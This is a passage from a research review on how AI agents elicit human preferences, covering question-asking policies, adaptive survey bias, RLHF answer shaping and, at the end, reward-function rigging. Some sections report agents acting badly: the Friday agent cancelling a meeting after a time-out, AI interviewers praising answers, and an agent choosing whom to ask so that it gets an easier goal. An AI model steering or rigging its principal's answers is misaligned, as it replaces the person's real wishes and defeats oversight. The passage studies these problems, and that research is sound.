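Most of these savings come from weighing searching against asking for each task separately. A policy that did this but ignored how the tasks delay each other was only 1.24% above the optimum. Coordinating the tasks to account for those delays helped more as the queue grew, saving 12% over the simpler policy with 48 tasks. In a trial with language-model agents that chose suppliers, when searching was expensive, coordination saved 11% if the person was rarely available and nothing if the person was always available. The 11% averages widely varying results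 from only ten sets of tasks, though the model predicted a similar saving of 9.4%.

The policy also needs estimates of how often the person is available and how likely searches are to succeed. When the availability estimate was 0.2 too low, the policy's average gap rose to 0.74%, and the simpler policy did better. A deployed system would have to learn these numbers from the person's behaviour.

The model's most restrictive assumptions are that every answer and every successful search is correct, and that an agent may never act on a guess. It therefore excludes the central choice in the VoI rule, which is whether to ask or to act on the current belief.

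### When the reply doesn't come

An agent that can't guess has to wait until the person answers. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) describe this problem in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*. Their research group at the University of Southern California gave each member a software agent, called Friday, that could reschedule meetings, order meals and volunteer its user for presentations. In an early version, if Friday had learned to leave a decision to its user, it waited indefinitely for a reply, so colleagues wasted time at meetings waiting for people who hadn't answered their agents.

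The researchers then had Friday act on its own if the user didn't reply within five minutes. This helped but caused new failures. One Friday agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting after a time-out. Another correctly applied a rule it had learned and postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

Scerri and colleagues concluded that the agent should plan the whole sequence in advance, including what to do if nobody replies. Suppose it asks the user and takes the decision back at time T. Let f(t) be the probability density of a reply at time t, and F(T) the probability of a reply by T. Q_H and Q_A are the expected quality of the user's decision and the agent's, and W(t) is the cost to everyone of having waited until t. The plan is worth

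∫₀ᵀ f(t) [Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + [1 − F(T)] [Q_A(T) − W(T)].

Suppose the flight agent that is 70% sure of the cheap fare has already sent its question. An answer would add 2.4 to the expected value of the booking, and each hour of delay costs 0.3 because fares are rising. If the chance of a reply is 50% in the first hour, 20% in the second if none has come, and 5% in the third if there is still none, the expected gains from waiting through those hours are 1.2, 0.48 and 0.12, before subtracting the cost of delay. The agent should wait up to two hours for a reply and then book, because the expected gain from a third hour is less than 0.3.

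An agent can also gain time, as Friday did by moving a meeting. One longer postponement would have been much less of a nuisance than 50 short ones, so the agent needs to plan the sequence. The group used agents that planned this way for several months, and Scerri and colleagues report that the agents made sensible decisions throughout.

This model lets the agent take a decision back and allows for imperfect decisions by the user, both of which Wang and colleagues leave out. But it doesn't let the agent look for the answer while it waits, and it doesn't handle a queue of questions from different agents. An assistant for a busy person would need to handle all four.

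### Questions for later tasks

An answer can also stay useful after the task is over, like the seat preference in the earlier flight example. In *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) study agents that serve the same user over many tasks and store the answers. In their example, asking a question carries a penalty of 0.15, and the answer improves each later flight booking by 0.05. Four flights are enough to make the question worthwhile, but an agent that considers only the current booking will never ask it, however often the user flies.

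Their method values a missing preference m as

Σ_k E[ΔU_k(m)] − λ C_ask(m) − β C_risk(m),

where ΔU_k(m) is the improvement in future task k from knowing m. C_ask is the effort of answering and C_risk the privacy risk of disclosing the answer, while λ and β set how much each one counts. A language model forecasts how often the user will need each of 16 kinds of task, such as booking a hotel or arranging a meeting. The agent solves a few sample tasks of each kind with and without the answer to see how much it helps. It then asks the questions with the highest net value per unit of effort, up to a limit for each session.

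Wang, Zeng and colleagues tested this on simulated users with 27 preferences each, about half of them unknown to the agent at the start. Over 20 tasks, 34.4% of the unknown preferences worth asking about were worth it only because the agent could use the answer repeatedly. A value-of-information rule that considered only the current task learned 5.1% of these preferences, while the new method learned 80.3%.

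The effect on the user was smaller than this contrast suggests. The table gives averages for 180 users over ten tasks, each scored from 0 to 1. Net utility is the total score minus penalties for effort and loss of privacy.

| Method | Questions | Task score | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 0 | 6.29 | 6.29 |
| Ask about everything | 13.5 | 7.26 | 4.92 |
| Value the current task only | 2.0 | 6.85 | 6.66 |
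| Value later tasks | 3.7 | 7.11 | 6.76 |
| Value later tasks, ignore effort | 6.7 | 7.18 | 6.50 |
| Best plan with full knowledge | 2.1 | 7.27 | 7.06 |

The advantage of looking ahead is 0.09 here, which is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Among users with preferences worth asking about only if the answers are reused, the advantage was 0.26 over 20 tasks and was statistically significant.

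The last row shows the best possible plan for an agent that already knows the user's answers and all the future tasks. It asks about as many questions as the rule that considers only the current task, but chooses better ones. Over 20 tasks, it acquired only 45% of the preferences whose benefit comes from reuse, compared with 80% for the new method. So the new method asks too many questions, which partly explains its high acquisition rate.

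The ideal plan also never asked about one of these preferences before the first task that used it. An agent can therefore count future flights when deciding whether the seat question is worth asking, but wait to ask it until the user books a flight. The question is probably also easier to answer then.

Forecasting the user's future tasks didn't help. Net utility was 6.755 with the language model's forecast and 6.760 when the researchers assumed that all 16 kinds of task were equally likely. Taking later tasks into account at all was what mattered, though the simulated users may have had unusually regular needs. The calculation also assumes that an answer stays valid for as long as the agent stores it.

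An agent that looks ahead needs a penalty for using a person's attention even more than one that doesn't, because almost any fact about the person might be useful someday. Without that penalty, the effort term, the look-ahead agent asked 1.79 times as many questions. Its task score rose by 0.07, but its net utility fell by 0.26, to below that of the rule that values only the current task.

Removing the privacy term raised the privacy risk of disclosed answers from 0.058 to 0.092 but changed the task score by only 0.007. Without it, the agent apparently asked for sensitive facts that it hardly needed. The simulated users refused every highly sensitive question, so the increase came entirely from milder ones. Real users may answer those without thinking about the risk, in which case only the agent's privacy term would limit what it collects.

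## Adaptive market surveys whose choice of questions biases the result

Most of the methods above use a person's earlier answers to choose the next question, so mistakes in those answers also affect what the agent asks. Market researchers have found that this can bias their estimates even when respondents answer honestly and nobody deliberately steers them.

The surveys discussed here use *conjoint analysis*, which treats a product as a bundle of features and estimates each feature's *partworth*, the value a person places on it. The value of a laptop bag, for example, is the sum of the partworths of its handle, pockets and other features. Researchers show people pairs of products and work out the partworths from their answers, rather than asking them to put a number on each feature. In these surveys, respondents state on a scale how much better one product is than the other.

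*The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* (Hauser and Toubia, 2005) examines a widely used program for such surveys, Adaptive Conjoint Analysis (ACA), which accounted for 37% of sales at its maker, Sawtooth Software, in 2001. ACA first asks how important each feature is and then asks about 20 comparisons. It chooses them by *utility balance*, showing the two products it predicts the respondent will value most equally. The usual argument for this rule is that close comparisons make people think harder and reveal more. The rule therefore favours hard questions, unlike the robot described earlier, which favoured easy ones.

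### How one error raises two estimates

Hauser and Toubia demonstrate the bias in a survey with two features and two questions. The partworths are w₁ and w₂, both positive, with w₁ the larger. The first question compares a bag that has only feature 1 with a bag that has only feature 2. The answer is

a = w₁ − w₂ + ε,

where ε is a random error that averages zero. The second question asks how much one of the features is worth on its own. Utility balance picks the feature that now seems less valuable, because bags with and without it should be closer in value. The researcher then uses a to work out the other partworth:

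- If a is positive, the second answer gives the estimate ŵ₂, and ŵ₁ = ŵ₂ + a.
- If a is negative, the second answer gives ŵ₁, and ŵ₂ = ŵ₁ − a.

The second answer is right on average, but the other estimate also contains the error from the first answer. ŵ₁ contains ε only when ε is above w₂ − w₁, which leaves out the most negative errors. ŵ₂ contains −ε only when ε is below w₂ − w₁, and then −ε is always positive. Their *Technical Appendix* works out both biases. Because ε averages zero, they come to the same amount,

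B = ∫ ε f(ε) dε, taken from w₂ − w₁ to infinity,

where f is the probability density of the error. The same amount is a larger proportion of the smaller partworth.

Suppose a pocket is worth $30 to the respondent and a handle $20. The first answer is equally likely to be $20 too high or $20 too low, and the second answer is exact.

| First answer (pocket minus handle) | Second question | Pocket estimate | Handle estimate |
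|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | Handle | $50 | $20 |
| −$10 | Pocket | $30 | $40 |
| Average | | $40 | $30 |

Both estimates are $10 too high on average, which is 33% for the pocket and 50% for the handle. If the researcher always asked about the handle second, the pocket estimate would be $50 half the time and $10 the other half, which averages to the correct $30. Under utility balance, the survey goes on to measure a feature directly if an error makes it look less valuable than it is, but leaves the error uncorrected if it makes the feature look more valuable.

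Hauser and Toubia explain this as a *winner's curse*. When several firms bid for an oil field, the winner tends to be the one that most overestimated the oil, so it pays too much. Similarly, a program that searches many pairs for the most balanced one tends to pick a pair that looks balanced partly because of earlier errors. The respondent then reports a bigger difference than the program predicted, and the program's estimates go up overall.

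### A thousand simulated respondents

To see how large the effect could be, Hauser and Toubia simulated 1,000 respondents who all had the same partworths for ten features of a laptop bag. Each answered 20 questions chosen by ACA, with errors that averaged zero. They then estimated each respondent's partworths by least squares, a standard method that finds the values that best fit the answers. The table shows five of the ten features.

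| Feature | True partworth | Average estimate | Excess | True value | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle | 10 | 11.8 | 18% | $15 | $15 |
| Price of $70 instead of $100 | 20 | 23.6 | 18% | $30 | $30 |
| Logo | 30 | 34.0 | 13% | $45 | $43 |
| Mesh pocket | 50 | 55.4 | 11% | $75 | $70 |
| Protective boot | 100 | 111.6 | 12% | $150 | $142 |

The dollar values come from comparing each partworth with that of the $30 price cut. Price has a small partworth in this example, so the survey exaggerates it more than most of the others, which makes the expensive features look less valuable in dollars than they are. A boot that cost $145 to make would be worth including according to the true partworths but not according to the estimates.

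### Eighty adaptive surveys and 88 fixed ones

Hauser and Toubia also used data from real people. *Application and Test of Web-based Adaptive Polyhedral Conjoint Analysis* describes an experiment that randomly assigned over 300 people to different surveys about laptop bags. Afterwards, each person received $100 to buy one of five new bags and kept the change. The researchers compared the 80 people who got ACA's questions with 88 who got a fixed set in which the features varied independently.

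After 16 questions, the partworths (the estimated values of each product feature) were on average 42% larger in the adaptive group. The estimated value of a handle was $27.91 in the adaptive survey and $15.54 in the fixed one, so a company planning to charge $20 for a handle would reach opposite conclusions about whether customers think it is worth the price.

This comparison is only suggestive, as Hauser and Toubia acknowledge. The two groups contained different people, and groups of this size can differ by chance even after random assignment. The true partworths are also unknown, so errors in the fixed survey could explain part of the difference. The results were also inconsistent across features. The partworth for size was five times as large in the adaptive group, but three of the ten partworths were smaller. In the simulation, smaller partworths tended to have larger percentage errors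 (a correlation of −0.78), but in the real data this relationship was weak and not statistically significant (−0.23).

The simulated bias was between 11% and 18%, so something else probably caused much of the 42% difference. Respondents may try to use the whole answer scale even when two products are close, as Green, Krieger and Agarwal proposed in 1991. That would inflate the partworths most in a survey made up of close comparisons. The answers to ACA's questions also contained 16% more random error than those to the fixed questions, which is some evidence against the claim that hard comparisons make people answer more carefully.

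### Isolating the cause

Simulations give better evidence about the cause because the researcher knows the true partworths and can change one thing at a time. Hauser and Toubia ran four tests.

In one test, the program picked at random among the questions its other rules allowed, without utility balance. With partworths spread evenly between 0 and 100, the average bias fell from 4.21 to 0.11. In another test, the program kept utility balance but asked only questions with the same number of features on each side. An unexpectedly large difference then raises some partworths and lowers others, so the changes should cancel out, and the bias disappeared (−0.25).

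The third test varied the number of questions. The bias grew for about the first 20 questions and then levelled off, so asking a few more would not have reduced it. A researcher who watched the estimates rise during a survey could mistakenly conclude that the respondents' preferences were changing, even though the simulated respondents' preferences were fixed.

In their last and most direct test, Hauser and Toubia kept the questions that ACA had chosen for each simulated respondent but drew new random errors for the answers. The bias became statistically insignificant. It therefore came from the link between the questions and the errors that had influenced their selection, not from the questions themselves.

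Adapting questions to the respondent doesn't always cause this bias. Hauser and Toubia cite a bias of at most 1% for *polyhedral* methods, which also use earlier answers but ask about whatever combination of features is most uncertain. Hauser and Toubia also found no sign of this bias in an adaptive survey where people chose a product without rating the difference.

Utility balance also didn't provide the extra information that was supposed to justify it. In the simulation, ACA's questions were 26.5% less efficient than a fixed set. If every pair were perfectly balanced, every answer would be zero apart from errors, and the researcher couldn't tell someone with large partworths from someone with small ones.

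### The reply from the likelihood principle

In *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing* (2007), Liu, Otter and Allenby argue that this bias shouldn't worry anyone who analyses the answers properly. The *likelihood* is the probability that a given set of partworths w assigns to the data. In an adaptive survey, the data include the questions q₁, q₂ and so on as well as the answers a₁, a₂ and so on, so the likelihood is a product over all of them:

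p(answers, questions | w) = Π_t p(a_t | q_t, w) × p(q_t | earlier questions and answers).

The second factor doesn't contain w. The program has no access to the true partworths, so they can affect its choice of question only through answers already in the record. The factor therefore cancels out of Bayes' rule, and the researcher's belief about w is the same as if someone had fixed those questions in advance. If the program always picks the same question after the same answers, the factor is 1. The *likelihood principle* holds that the likelihood contains all the information in the data about w, so on this view the way the program chose the questions doesn't matter.

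In a conference paper published by Sawtooth Software (2008), Liu and colleagues reproduce the bias that Hauser and Toubia describe. They use three questions per respondent, and the third depends on the answers to the first two. The true partworths are 1 and 2, but the estimates average 1.198 and 2.406. Liu and colleagues object that these averages are taken over hypothetical repetitions of the survey, while a researcher has only one set of answers.

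The pocket and handle example shows how both sides can be right. Suppose a respondent first says that the pocket is worth $30 more than the handle, and then that the handle is worth $20. The estimate for the pocket is $50. If the first answer was $20 too high, the pocket's true value is $30, and if it was $20 too low, the true value is $70. If both errors are equally common among people who give these answers, the pocket's average value to them is $50. Hauser and Toubia average over everyone with the same true values, whereas Liu and colleagues consider everyone who gave the same answers. Liu and colleagues' reply is convincing for an agent acting for one person, because the agent knows that person's answers but not the true values.

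The correct estimate depends on the agent's initial belief. If fewer respondents value pockets at $70 than at $30, the estimate should be below $50. Least squares applied to one respondent ignores how common each value is, while Bayes' rule accounts for it if the agent's initial belief is accurate.

A company usually wants the average for all its customers. Suppose every customer values the pocket at $30 and the handle at $20. Averaging the customers' separate estimates gives $40 and $30, as in the table. Fitting a single pair of partworths to all the same answers instead gives the correct values, because the first answers average $10, the customers asked about the pocket say $30, and those asked about the handle say $20. So the bias in this example comes from estimating each person's values separately and then averaging.

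### When customers differ

Combining everyone's answers creates a different problem if the analysis treats all customers as alike. Suppose half of them value the pocket at $40 and the handle at $20, the rest value them the other way round, and nobody makes mistakes. The survey's second question is always about the feature the customer values less, so everyone answers $20. Fitting one pair of partworths to all the answers then gives $20 for both features, although the true average is $30. A model that lets customers differ would also use each person's first answer and recover $40 and $20 for each of them.

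Hauser and Toubia call this selection bias. In a simulation with varied respondents, fitting one set of partworths to all the answers made the average partworth 41% too low. They report that a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates each person's partworths together with their distribution in the population, also gave averages that were too low. But according to Liu and colleagues, such a model isn't affected by the bias.

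Danaf, Guevara and colleagues (2020), in *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts*, suggest a way to reconcile these results. Hauser and Toubia estimated the partworths without using respondents' initial statements about how important each feature was. Their technical appendix confirms this for the main simulation, in which ACA did use the statements to choose questions. This omission probably explains the low averages from the hierarchical model. It can't fully explain the winner's curse, which appears in the two-question survey even though the researcher uses both answers.

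### What the record has to contain

Danaf and colleagues extend the likelihood argument to recommender systems and to surveys in which people choose from a menu. They ask whether the estimates approach the truth as the number of respondents grows, which is less demanding than being right on average in every small sample. Their answer is yes, under these conditions:

- The first questions don't depend on the respondent's own preferences or errors.
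- The analysis includes all the answers that helped to choose later questions.
- The model is right about how people answer and how they differ.
- Preferences stay the same during the survey, or the model represents how they change.

They tested the second condition with 10,000 simulated people who chose among monthly travel plans. Each person saw 16 menus of three plans and could decline all three. The first two menus were random, and a recommender system chose the rest to suit what it had learned about the person. The table shows the estimated average monthly value of each feature. The last column is the value of having any plan, which is negative because people would on average rather not have one.

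| Menus used for the estimate | Public transport | Bike sharing | Any plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| True average | $100 | $50 | −$50 |
| 1 and 2 | $94 | $50 | −$50 |
| 1 to 3 | $96 | $49 | −$50 |
| 3 only | $191 | $91 | $99 |
| 3 to 5 | $118 | $59 | −$15 |
| 3 to 16 | $100 | $50 | −$42 |
| 1 to 16 | $99 | $50 | −$51 |

With the whole record, the estimates were close to the truth at every stage. With the third menu alone, the estimates for public transport and bike sharing were nearly twice the true values. The system had recommended plans with public transport to people who seemed to like it, and an analysis that doesn't account for this overestimates how much everyone likes it. A shortage of data doesn't explain the error, since the two random menus alone gave good estimates.

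The error shrank as people answered more questions, because the later answers outweighed the missing ones. But even after 14 further menus, the estimated value of having a plan was $8 too high. The error was largest when people answered few questions, and a busy person might answer only three or four. The error can also go in either direction, so a researcher can't apply one standard correction. When the system instead recommended the plans most similar to the person's last choice, dropping the first two menus made this estimate far too low (−$137) instead of far too high.

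An agent can also break the first condition without deleting anything. Danaf and colleagues give the example of a transport survey that shows car options only to people who said beforehand they were willing to buy a car. If the researcher analyses only the main survey, that survey's starting point already depends on the respondents' preferences. Starting from other people's data, as the prenatal-testing method did, avoids this problem because those data don't depend on the new patient's answers.

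### Summaries of earlier answers

Agents that serve someone for months often can't keep every conversation in context, so they may replace old answers with a summary. A requirement that Otter sets out in the same Sawtooth Software volume as the conference paper applies to these summaries. He was analysing a survey in which people design their own laptop, then rule out unacceptable ones, and finally choose among the rest. The final choices can't be analysed alone, because the earlier stages determined which laptops people saw. The analysis must include those stages too, and its model must extract at least as much information from them as the survey used to choose its later questions.

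A summary that preserves the agent's whole belief meets this requirement, because the agent can keep updating that belief by Bayes' rule as if it still had the answers. A note such as "prefers cheap fares" does not meet it, because the note omits how sure the agent was and why. A language-model agent might also choose its next question after rereading the full conversation but calculate its probabilities from the note alone. Details missing from the note would then affect its questions but not its belief, which has the same effect as discarding answers.

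An agent with a complete record of the answers can still misestimate the partworths if its response model is wrong. If people stretch their answers to fill the scale, as Green and colleagues suspected, a survey full of close comparisons will exaggerate small differences, and an agent that takes the answers at face value will overestimate the partworths.

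## Displays and wording that shift the answer

If an agent's response model doesn't match the way people answer, its designers can change the model or try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) took the second approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train AI systems from people's choices between pairs of examples. An algorithm infers a *reward function* from those choices, which assigns points to each step the system might take, and the system learns to collect as many points as possible. The reward function plays the same role as the principal's utility function in earlier sections.

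The bias in the last section came from which questions a program selected. Answers also depend on how the agent presents the options, even when everyone sees the same pair.

### What a choice might mean

Participants compared short drives by a delivery van on a grid. Each move deducted one point and each coin added one. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, while hitting a sheep lost 50 and ended the drive.

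People might judge a drive σ in several ways. One is by its *partial return*, the points collected during the drive:

R(σ) = Σ_t r_t.

Another is by the *change in expected return*, which also counts the position where the van ends up. If V\*(s) is the expected number of points still to come from position s under perfect driving, then

Δ(σ) = R(σ) + V\*(s_end) − V\*(s_start).

A third is by *regret*, which adds up how far each move fell short of the best available one:

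G(σ) = Σ_t [V\*(s_t) − Q\*(s_t, a_t)].

Q\*(s, a) is the expected number of points from making move a at position s and driving perfectly afterwards. All three use the earlier logistic model with γ = 1, replacing utility with R, Δ or −G.

Suppose the destination is six moves away, the final move earns 50 with no deduction, and the van can collect each coin only once. The best possible total is then 45.

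| Drive | Points so far | Points still possible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three moves away from the destination, collecting a coin | −2 | 42 | 40 |
| Three moves towards the destination | −3 | 48 | 45 |

The partial return model predicts that 73% of people will prefer the detour, because it has one more point so far. The regret model predicts that 99% will prefer the direct drive, because the detour has given up 5 points. If people judge by regret, an algorithm that assumes partial return will infer from their choices that coins matter less to them than they do, or that driving towards the destination is rewarding in itself.

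Regret and change in expected return can disagree only when chance is involved. If two people buy lottery tickets and one wins, the winner has the higher change in expected return, but both have the same regret because they made the same decision.

When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked "Which path do you prefer?" in the original van game, regret correctly predicted 69 to 70% of the choices and partial return 54 to 55%. Most RLHF research still assumes partial return, which is simpler to work with.

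### Displaying, training and rewording

The researchers taught all participants the point values first, so they knew the true reward function. The learning algorithm had only the participants' choices. They then tried three ways of making people's choices fit a target model:

- **Display.** The screen showed each drive's partial return or regret. Nobody told participants to use these numbers.
- **Training.** Participants learned to calculate one of the quantities and practised with feedback. The question then asked for that quantity, for example which path had the highest "score so far".
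- **Wording.** Only the question changed. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" was meant to encourage partial return, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage regret.

The table shows how often the target model correctly predicted people's choices. The last column shows whether the learned reward function more often led to near-optimal driving. The researchers defined near-optimal as more than 90% of the way from random to perfect driving.

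| Study | Target model | People (target/control) | Correct: control | Correct: target | Better driving? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Partial return | 39/42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Display | Regret | 43/42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10/10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | No |
| Training | Regret | 10/10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10/10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | Yes |
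| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10/10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | Yes |
| Wording | Partial return | 9/9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | Yes |
| Wording | Regret | 9/9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | Yes |
| Wording, game with chance | Change in expected return | 10/10 | 67.8% | 69.4% | Yes |
| Wording, game with chance | Regret | 10/10 | 65.9% | 61.2% | Mixed |

Displaying the numbers had a large effect even without an instruction to use them. However, the groups in that study judged different mixes of drives. Pairs from a second round of data collection, in which one drive ended early, made up 21% of the control group's data but 41 to 46% of the other groups'. Some of these pairs may have been easier to predict, so the display's own effect could be smaller than it appears in the table.

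In the training study, all groups judged the same pairs, and training still raised the fit with partial return by 22 percentage points. Partial return training also carried over to a new game with a spaceship and different point values, but regret training didn't. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that people in the regret group were tired after learning a complicated calculation and then a second game. That group did report more difficulty concentrating than the people who had learned partial return, though their average was only 2.4 on a scale where 7 meant "very difficult".

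Rewording the question had a smaller effect, and it improved the fit by a statistically significant amount only for partial return. In the game with chance, the researchers asked people which path they would "prefer to start with", to encourage them to judge by change in expected return. The question significantly shifted answers towards regret instead. The researchers had chosen their main questions by voting among themselves on a shortlist, so this result is a reason for designers not to rely on intuition about what a question will do.

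The training and wording studies had only nine or ten people in each group. Their significance tests treat hundreds of answers as independent, but answers from the same person tend to be alike, so the results are less certain than the p-values suggest. The researchers also discarded data from people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred a drive that hit a sheep. This removed 33 of 60 people in the wording study. In the training study, it removed 9 of 19 people from each of the control and partial return groups but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

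### Clearer answers or obedient ones

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they try to change only how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. On this view, the reward function in a person's head stays the same, and the training or the question changes the rule the person uses to turn it into a choice.

The question "Which path do you prefer?" doesn't specify whether to judge the points collected (partial return) or the driver's decisions (regret), so people have to pick an interpretation. If the algorithm assumes a different one, it will misinterpret honest answers. No wording is entirely neutral, but a designer has to choose one. Researchers also suggest deliberately asking several kinds of question. In a lottery, for example, answers about partial return show that winning is better than losing, while answers about regret show whether buying a ticket was a good idea.

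There is good evidence that the training changed how people chose, rather than simply teaching them the point values better. If they had only learned the point values better, their choices should have fitted both models better. Instead, people trained on partial return fitted the regret model worse than the control group did, which means the training also moved them away from the rule they would otherwise have used.

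In ordinary use, nobody knows the true reward function. An agent can measure how well its model predicts the principal's answers, but a better fit may only mean that the principal has learned to give the answers the model predicts.

The earlier flight agent represents travellers only by their attitude to price. When it asks "Which ticket do you prefer?", its principal sometimes pays more for a ticket that allows changes, and the agent predicts 70% of the choices. When it asks "Which ticket is better value?", the principal nearly always picks the cheaper one, and the agent predicts 95%. The second question gets answers that fit the agent's model better, but they no longer reflect the principal's wish for a ticket that allows changes.

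The experiments provide some evidence against this worry. The researchers could compare each learned reward function with the true one, and the learned function usually led to better driving than the control group's. So when people have a clear goal, a question that matches the algorithm's assumptions can help them convey it.

But the same results show that fit is an unreliable measure of success. Training people to use partial return greatly improved the fit but led to worse driving, probably because an algorithm that assumes partial return needs comparisons in which one drive ends early, and the study had too few of the right kind. Adding 50 artificial comparisons of this kind improved the driving. In the spaceship game, regret training improved the result without improving the fit. An agent that could measure only fit would have drawn the wrong conclusion in both cases.

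The design can't show whether the method preserves preferences that people already have. Participants were pursuing points that the researchers had assigned, so they had no wishes of their own about the van's route that the training could suppress. People trained on partial return may have followed a rule they didn't fully accept. On a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"), they rated their agreement with the rule at 4.2 on average, compared with 6.3 for people trained on regret. Yet each rule predicted about 75% of its group's choices.

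A better test would start with people's own preferences, learn a reward function from their answers to each wording, and have them compare the resulting behaviour without knowing which wording produced it. Bıyık and colleagues had participants make a similar comparison between robot movements. Even then, people who had just been trained to look at the score might also judge the final behaviour by its score.

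### When the display shows the agent's own guess

The display study calculated its numbers from the true reward function. An agent still learning what someone wants could display only its own estimate, which might be wrong.

Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, studied the effect of such estimates by having people re-rate films while a recommender system displayed predictions of their ratings. The researchers had altered some of the predictions and left others accurate, but people tended to rate towards the displayed number either way. Changing the rating scale made little difference by comparison, since people rated fairly consistently across scales. Users could also detect a system that manipulated its predictions, which limits how far a dishonest designer could go but offers less protection against unintentional errors.

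*Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* reports laboratory experiments in which people's ratings of television programmes moved towards the system's prediction, even though they had just watched the programmes. The effect was linear and depended on how reliable the system seemed. An agent that is usually right may therefore influence its principal most when it is wrong.

A simple formula shows why this is a problem for learning. Let x be the rating someone would give without a display, p the displayed prediction, and α the strength of the pull. The person answers

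y = x + α(p − x).

If a person's own rating x is 3 stars, the displayed prediction p is 4 and its influence α is 0.3, the person answers 3.3. The prediction was off by a full star but appears to be off by only 0.7. In general, displaying the prediction shrinks its apparent error to 1 − α times the real error, so the system looks more accurate the more it influences people. If the system then treats the answer as independent evidence, it counts its own prediction twice.

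A system that knew α could recover the original rating from

x = (y − αp) / (1 − α).

But correcting answers for the display's pull makes them less accurate for anyone the display doesn't affect. If such a person answers 3, correcting for a pull of 0.3 changes the answer to 2.57. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) found that correcting ratings after collection worked badly, most likely because the pull varies between users and between items. It recommends avoiding the bias when collecting the ratings.

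Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, found that graphical displays biased ratings less than numerical ones, but no design removed the bias. It is safer for an agent to ask first and show its guess afterwards, though this takes more of the principal's time. If the agent offers a pre-filled answer instead, it should treat acceptance as weak evidence of what the principal wants, as with the highlighted fare in the earlier example.

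### Encouragement and suggestions from AI interviewers

A language model can also influence an answer through its replies. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Aßenmacher and colleagues, 2024) compared five interviews about politics and democracy conducted by GPT-4 with six on the same topics conducted by students. GPT-4 and the students had instructions not to judge or suggest answers. Two research assistants checked every interviewer turn against the guidelines.

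GPT-4 broke a guideline 72 times per interview on average, and the students 64 times, including harmless lapses such as failing to repeat an answer back. GPT-4 judged answers about 2.4 times as often per interview as the students did, and committed 67% of these violations overall. It typically did this by encouraging the respondent, and told one that their definition of politics was "quite insightful". The students suggested answers about 2.5 times as often per interview as GPT-4 did, and committed 75% of those violations.

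This early result comes from a very small study, which doesn't show whether the praise changed what anyone said next. Praise could plausibly matter more to an agent learning preferences than to a pollster, because someone who hears that a choice is sensible has less reason to reconsider it.

Instructions that work with one model may also fail with another. In a larger study also called *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) told an AI interviewer to remain neutral and not to steer its 571 respondents. When they tried the same prompts with the newer GPT-5 before the main study, it lost focus and asked too many follow-up questions, so they kept the older GPT-4o. Designers who have checked an agent's questions for bias should check them again after changing the model. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which AI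 telephone interviewers got more complete responses than web forms but had a higher risk of asking leading questions.

An assistant can narrow a choice before the person has considered it. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested language models on 20 choices that depend on the user's priorities, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance. With neutral information in memory, the models recommended an option without explaining the trade-off in at most 3% of answers. A stored preference for short answers raised this to 38% for Gemini and 33% for DeepSeek, but only to 3% for a model called Luna. One Gemini model recommended the train to a user travelling to Edinburgh with two young children, without giving the case for flying.

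A preference about length had affected the advice itself. The study did not measure what users then chose, but the findings on displayed ratings suggest that some would follow the suggestion. If the assistant recorded their agreement as a preference for trains, it would base its next suggestion on an answer it had helped to produce.

Some people form a preference only after seeing examples, as with sweater necklines in *Beyond expert users* (2026), so offering no options isn't always practical. A more balanced format gives a benefit and a drawback for each option, as the questions in *Is That Clear?* (2026) do. This takes longer to read, and it still leaves out any option or consideration the designer didn't think of.

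An agent also can't rely on people to pick the more accurate form of questioning. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared preferences that people wrote as instructions for an AI with preferences inferred from their choices. As few as two choices predicted people's preferences as well as their written instructions did. But participants misjudged how well the two methods worked and often chose the less accurate one.

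## Choosing whom to ask: the child and the two parents

In the last section, researchers and designers chose the displays and wording that shifted people's answers. An agent that can predict how someone will answer could make such choices itself, and ask whichever question would get the answer easiest to act on. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, work out when an agent would gain from this.

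In the running example, a child can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts the answer as its goal. Success is easier for a banker, so the child scores 10 if its goal is banking and 1 if its goal is medicine. A child who knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father will say "doctor" gets the higher score by asking its mother.

The general case is an agent that learns its goal while acting. A *history* h is everything the agent has done and observed, and a *learning process* is any rule that turns a history into a probability P(R | h) for each goal R. If the agent follows a policy π, a plan for what to do in every situation, its expected reward is

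V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R(h),

where R(h) is the history's score on goal R. The policy affects both how well the agent does and which goal it ends up with. The agent can therefore raise V(π) by making an easy goal more likely.

### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable

A learning process is *riggable* if the agent's actions can shift the goal it will end up with on average. It is *unriggable* if that average stays the same whatever the agent does. It is *uninfluenceable* if the goal depends only on facts the agent can't change. In that case each possible world μ has its own probability P(R | μ) for each goal, and

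P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

The agent's actions then affect only how much it finds out about the world it is in.

Which definition fits the child depends on what it believes about its parents.

| The child's belief | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
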